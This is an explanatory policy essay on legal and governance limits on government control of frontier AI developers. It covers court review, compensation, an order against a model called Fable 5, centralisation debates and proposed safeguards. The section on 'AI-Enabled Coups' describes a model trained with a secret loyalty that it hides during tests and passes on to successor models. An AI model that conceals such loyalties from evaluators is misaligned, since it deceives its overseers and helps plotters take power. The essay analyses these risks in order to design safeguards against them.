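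Some of the evidence for a prediction may be classified. An American judge can read it without showing it to the company or its lawyers, and the government can sometimes keep it out of the case by claiming that it is a state secret. But in 2014 an appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned firm was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind President Obama's order that it sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The Supreme Court relied only on the public record when it upheld the TikTok law in January 2025.

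An AI developer may learn from the unclassified evidence that officials fear a cyberattack, but not which test its model failed. The company could then neither dispute the result nor fix the flaw.

### Britain, Europe and foreign owners

British judges can cancel a minister's decision if it was unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair, but they cannot strike down an act of Parliament. A developer could challenge a direction given under a law like the Steel Industry Act. If the law itself violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a judge could only say so and leave Parliament to decide how to respond.

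The Convention's first protocol protects "possessions", which include shares and intellectual property. A state may take property or control its use if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects a state that takes property to pay compensation reasonably related to its value, but often accepts no compensation when the state only controls how the property is used. A government that wants to avoid a large bill therefore has a reason to leave the shares with their owners.

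Even outright nationalisation can require little or no compensation. The shareholders of Northern Rock, a bank that Britain nationalised in 2008, received nothing because the valuer had to assume that the bank had no state support. British courts upheld this, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint in 2012. The same reasoning would not apply to a profitable AI developer that had never needed a rescue.

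Judges in Britain and the European Union also test whether a measure is proportionate. They ask whether it can achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. A developer could argue that officials should have tried restricting one dangerous feature before withdrawing the whole model. Courts still give ministers wide latitude on security. In 2022 ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment firm with sanctioned Russian shareholders, to sell a small English broadband company. LetterOne sold it in 2023, and the High Court rejected its challenge in November 2024, almost two years after the order.

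Britain handles secret evidence by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for the company but generally cannot discuss it with the company. The EU's highest court has gone further in sanctions cases, requiring authorities to disclose at least a summary of their reasons.

A foreign owner may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Independent arbitrators decide these claims, and they usually award money rather than cancel the order. Jingye's treaty claim over British Steel is limited because the 1986 agreement between Britain and China offers arbitration only on the amount of compensation for expropriation. Tribunals have disagreed about whether such wording also lets them decide if an expropriation took place. Google could not bring a similar claim as an American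 investor in DeepMind, because Britain and the United States have no investment treaty.

Governments can plead national security in these cases, with mixed success. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas the use of satellite spectrum, partly because India's armed forces wanted it. Five years later a tribunal found that security needs justified taking 60 per cent of the spectrum and that India owed Devas's investors compensation for the rest.

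### Whether a ruling comes in time

American courts can act quickly by their own standards. The table counts days from the government's action.

| Dispute | Ruling on temporary relief | Ruling on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | 1 day, refused; 22 days, granted but suspended the same day | 55 days, for the companies |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | 27 days, granted | 181 days, for Anthropic |
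| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | 36 days, refused | 206 days, for the Pentagon |

The order against Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so even a court as fast as the one in California would have ruled nine days after it ended.

Rozenshtein, citing Charlie Bullock, expects that a developer facing an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within days. If it refused to comply while it waited, its executives could be prosecuted. But some compliance can't be fully reversed. If the developer hands over a copy of its weights and wins in court days later, the judge can order officials to delete the copy, but they will still have what they learned from it.

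A company that wins may also receive no money. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can cancel an order but cannot award damages, and a company can generally claim compensation for a taking only if the officials had authority to act. If an unlawful order kept 100,000 chips idle for three weeks at $2 an hour each, the developer would lose about $101 million and might be unable to recover it. The government can also base the same restriction on several statutes, and the company then has to win on every one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the government "only had to win once" against Anthropic, so the company's victory in California was not enough on its own.

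Delay can hurt the government just as badly. If officials halt a 29-day training run and a judge suspends their order on the first day, the company can finish the model before a court like the one in Washington decides whether the suspension should continue. The officials might win the case six months later, but the training run would already be over.

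## The case for and against this control, and how it could be limited

Courts can strike down an unlawful order, but a lawful order can still be unwise. The case for giving governments this power depends on whether they would make better decisions than the companies, and on what would stop officials from abusing that power.

### Why a state might need the last word

The AI systems a company trains will affect people who have never used its products. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a private developer loses legitimacy once its decisions could affect humanity as a whole, because nothing guarantees that it will share the benefits. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, has stated a similar view in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which maintains that representative government, rather than any single company, should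 decide the pace of AI development.

This argument supports a law more strongly than it supports a letter from a cabinet secretary. It is also weaker outside the United States. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*), so an elected US government answers to few of the people its decisions would affect.

Competition gives governments another reason to intervene. Belfield observes that rivals, shareholders and shrinking cash reserves push companies to release models quickly, while other people suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose each of two developers would lose $5 million a day if it paused alone, but nothing if both paused. Both might want a 30-day pause for safety tests, yet neither will risk losing $150 million by trusting the other to pause. A government can order both to pause,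 but it has no such power over a foreign competitor.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible. The note also predicts that regulation will curb the worst effects of racing, which suggests that the state would still have to do some of the restraining.

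The security argument for government control is the hardest to dispute. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, and a developer needs the top two to resist a determined state. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached even the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect weights from a well-resourced state without government help.

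At the highest security levels, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and ask permission to travel to conferences. A company that imposed these rules alone would lose researchers to its rivals. It also could not legally turn away non-citizens unless the US government required it to. However, a government can guard a company's weights, or make the company guard them, without deciding what the company's models learn or who may use them, so the security argument, though urgent, justifies much less control than it may seem to.

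### How a few officials could entrench themselves

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most serious objection to government control. Someone who wants to seize power, or stay in office illegally, needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check.

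Those systems would also have to obey the right person. A head of state might openly order that military AI follow his commands. Alternatively, someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would hide during tests. If the model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

The plotters would be safer still if nobody else had comparable models. A small group with sole access to the best systems for hacking, weapons design and strategy could prepare while nobody else could match it, or perhaps even notice. It could then stage a military coup, or keep the outward forms of democracy while dismantling the courts and elections.

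Each step could fail. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a model cannot occupy a parliament building without them, however well it plans. A rival developer or an outside tester might discover the secret loyalty. The danger grows as governments automate their armed forces and as one project pulls ahead of the rest, so it is more a reason to design powers carefully now than evidence that today's export orders threaten democracy.

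Some powers would help a plotter far more than others. The power to halt a training run alone gives an official no model to misuse, but the powers to order a model retrained, decide who sees the test results and reserve the model for government use would together give a plotter most of what they need. A veto over release can also become exclusive access if officials keep using the model while everyone else waits.

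Company executives could also attempt a coup, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar stress, and executives start with better access to the training process than officials do. An embedded official might catch a chief executive who tried to build a secret loyalty into a model, so leaving developers alone does not solve the problem. Allowing several independent groups to inspect the models and object would offer better protection.

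### Favouritism, delay and foreign rivals

Officials can misuse control in more ordinary ways. The R Street Institute expects companies to spend their effort on pleasing politicians once politicians decide who may operate. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board under President Carter. The board set American airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that it had become so protective of the existing airlines that the government should abolish it.

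R Street's essay mainly attacks public ownership, but Kahn's experience also applies to control without ownership, because the airlines were private companies. The same is true of the essay's complaint that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. A regulator that must approve each new model would have similar leverage over a chatbot's answers.

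R Street also warns that reviews and licences would slow innovation. The harm depends on what the government delays. Delaying a slightly better writing assistant by a month does little harm, but delaying a model that finds flaws in hospital software leaves hospitals exposed to those flaws for longer. Officials may be too cautious because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a benefit they delayed.

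Visible state control could also alarm other countries. Forethought thinks that if the United States merged its AI projects, China might do the same, work faster and try harder to steal model weights. Suppose American developers would reach some capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 36. If pooling American chips cut the American time to 20 months, and China's response cut the Chinese time to 30, the American lead would shrink from 12 months to 10. The US government would also find it politically harder to pause a project that it had justified as a race against China.

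A rule that only delayed releases would probably alarm the Chinese government less than one that sped up American development. But a developer that had to stop training would lose ground to foreign developers however China reacted. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger if foreign developers are well behind or agree to pause too.

### One project, an allied project or many companies

Much of the theoretical dispute is about centralisation, or merging Western AI development into a single project. This is a separate question from how much control the state has, because a government could hold a veto over five separate companies or leave a single merged company to make its own decisions.

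Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. Its best guess is that centralisation would be harmful, mostly because it would concentrate power. A single project would face no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. Legal checks could help, but a government could reverse them because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, and acknowledges that a higher estimate could change its answer.

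They also reject the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If training a model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. They expect the US government to be heavily involved in any case, through defence contracts and partnerships, and in effect assume that it could take over but does not have to.

Some of Forethought's proposals for keeping several AI projects going would require a powerful state. The government could make the leading developer sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. It could also require every developer to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought's case against centralisation is therefore compatible with giving the government strong consent rights over private companies.

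Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He ranks it against a purely private project and a project run by one state, with 1 as the best score:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
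| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. If they are added up, the private and national projects tie, so his case depends on whether allies would really restrain Washington. He expects the US government to be the main decision-maker. Allies and companies could object or withdraw, but not outvote it. Their power to withdraw would matter most while the project still needed Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories, and much less once the chips were running in American data centres.

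Like Cheng and Katzke, Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely, partly because the government lacks the skills to run such a project. He therefore assumes that officials need willing companies. But in a later phase of his plan, chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership, so companies outside it could not compete. Joining would then be about as voluntary as taking part in the White House framework.

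The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a government could take over private AI companies and might well try. In his "open global investment" model, private companies develop AGI under a host government's rules, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Treaties could reinforce these promises, and the companies could spread their data centres across several countries. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights.

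Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared a project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96, or one minus the American share of the world's population (4.2 per cent). He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

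That comparison is a better guide to money than to power. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

The host government's remaining powers are a bigger problem. Bostrom would let it block products, vet technical staff and halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. A government with those powers would have little need to expropriate anyone, because it could refuse approval until the company did what it wanted. Investors in Norway or Singapore would still keep their shares and dividends. His safeguards protect ownership well but do much less to prevent effective control. Bostrom presents this governance model as an option to compare with others and does not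 claim great confidence in it.

*AGI and World Government*, another Forethought paper, considers the possibility that the first AGI project could lead to a world government. It argues that, in that case, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to lead the project than a company or a single state, under an arrangement with an explicit time limit. Such a limit would be harder to enforce than to write, because the coalition would be far more powerful by the time it had to hand over control.

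### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Both companies called for new federal law in June 2026, but they wanted different things from it. Anthropic called for a statutory process on 12 June, the day it received the order against Fable 5, so it was also arguing that the order was unfair. A statute with clear standards would have given the company reasons it could respond to and a better case in court.

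OpenAI had published its blueprint ten days earlier. It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the launch. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, hire independent auditors every year and protect employees who reported dangers.

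OpenAI would benefit from several of these rules. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks, which could rule out California's proposed shutdown power. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not passed through a recognised evaluation, a condition established developers could meet more easily than a new competitor. Because CAISI would have no veto, OpenAI would keep the final decision on its own releases, even though it argues that companies should not set the pace alone.

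Neither proposal would let officials stop a training run. Anthropic's statement concerns only deployments. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine internal use and progress towards self-improving AI and report to CAISI, which would at least give the government better information.

Groups with less to gain than the companies also want a proper procedure. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, thought the Fable 5 order strengthened the case for Congress to pass a law. AI Village, a group of security researchers, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate their companies but asks for a more transparent process. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss the companies' complaints about procedure as self-interest, though it doesn't settle how strong the powers should be.

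### Limits on the power and what they would cost

In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht expects the state to take control despite criticism, because the security risks are real and officials will not tolerate them. He would therefore divide the power among civilian and intelligence agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He also wants Congress to act before the next crisis, since laws passed in a panic, such as the Patriot Act, tend to give the executive more power. A law passed in advance could include seven limits.

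Published triggers would stop officials from inventing a reason to act against a company they dislike. The law would state which capabilities or events allow an order and what the order may require. The United States currently relies on a classified threshold and an unpublished framework, and Representative Gregory Meeks has complained that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to individual companies, according to S&P Global.

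The questions in a hacking test can stay secret even if the rules for acting on the results are public. Officials could act at once on a danger covered by the published triggers, but they would have to wait for an amendment to act on any other, so the law might allow a 72-hour order for unforeseen dangers. Forethought has proposed a trigger for a much larger intervention, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries once AI crossed defined thresholds.

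The British steel law, which had no expiry date, shows that a temporary power can become permanent. An expiry date prevents this without delaying the first order. But officials later have to stop and justify any renewal, and a company may wait for the order to lapse. Renewals can also become routine unless each one requires new evidence.

Requiring officials to notify the legislature prevents them from using these powers in secret. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. If officials had to notify Congress within 24 hours of an order, the rule would add some paperwork but would not delay the order. Notifying Congress beforehand would take longer, and the news could leak. A briefing is also a weak check if the members who receive it are not allowed to discuss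 it with anyone.

Two-person authorisation guards against one official acting out of spite or by mistake. If two independent officials would each wrongly approve one bad order in ten and wrongly refuse one good order in ten, requiring both to sign lets through only 1 per cent of bad orders but blocks 19 per cent of good ones. If any two of three such officials can sign, both error rates are 2.8 per cent. With deputies on call, getting two signatures might take an hour or two. The calculation no longer holds if all three officials owe their jobs to the same president, so at least one should come from outside the administration.

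Engineers could build a similar rule into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Bostrom mentions a version in which a set number of parties could together disable the chips remotely.

Requiring independent technical findings would protect a company from an order based on a misunderstanding or a pretext, and would have addressed Anthropic's complaint that the Fable 5 letter gave no specifics. This limit would probably delay action the most, because a careful evaluation takes days or weeks. The law could let officials act at once but cancel the order if outside experts had not supported it within a week. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the people who measure risks separate from those who manage them. That also makes sense here, because an agency that has just shut down a product has a reason to find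 it dangerous.

Bans on certain uses would keep officials from using a safety power against their opponents. The law could forbid them to use a controlled model for domestic political surveillance or to build in loyalty to a person or party. Forethought suggests that a centralised project might also be barred from lobbying or investing in media companies. Such bans would not slow an order to stop a training run, though lawyers might need hours to decide whether an urgent intelligence task was allowed. A developer could train its models to refuse the banned uses, but after the Washington ruling on Anthropic it would need a clear legal exception to do so without risking its Pentagon contracts.

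Staff who report abuse need protection because outsiders may otherwise never learn that officials have broken the other rules. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that existing protection for contractors' employees can depend on a "substantial and specific danger". She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Employees should also be able to go to Congress or an inspector general, since the agency itself may be responsible. Reporting need not delay an order, but investigators would have to spend time on mistaken reports, and some disclosures could expose secrets.

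The Fable 5 order shows how several of these limits might work together. If two of three officials had signed it on 12 June, Congress would have known by the next evening and independent experts would have reported by 19 June. With a 14-day limit, the order would have expired on 26 June, four days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it. Lutnick could still have acted on the first afternoon, but he would have needed evidence to keep the order in force for those last four days.
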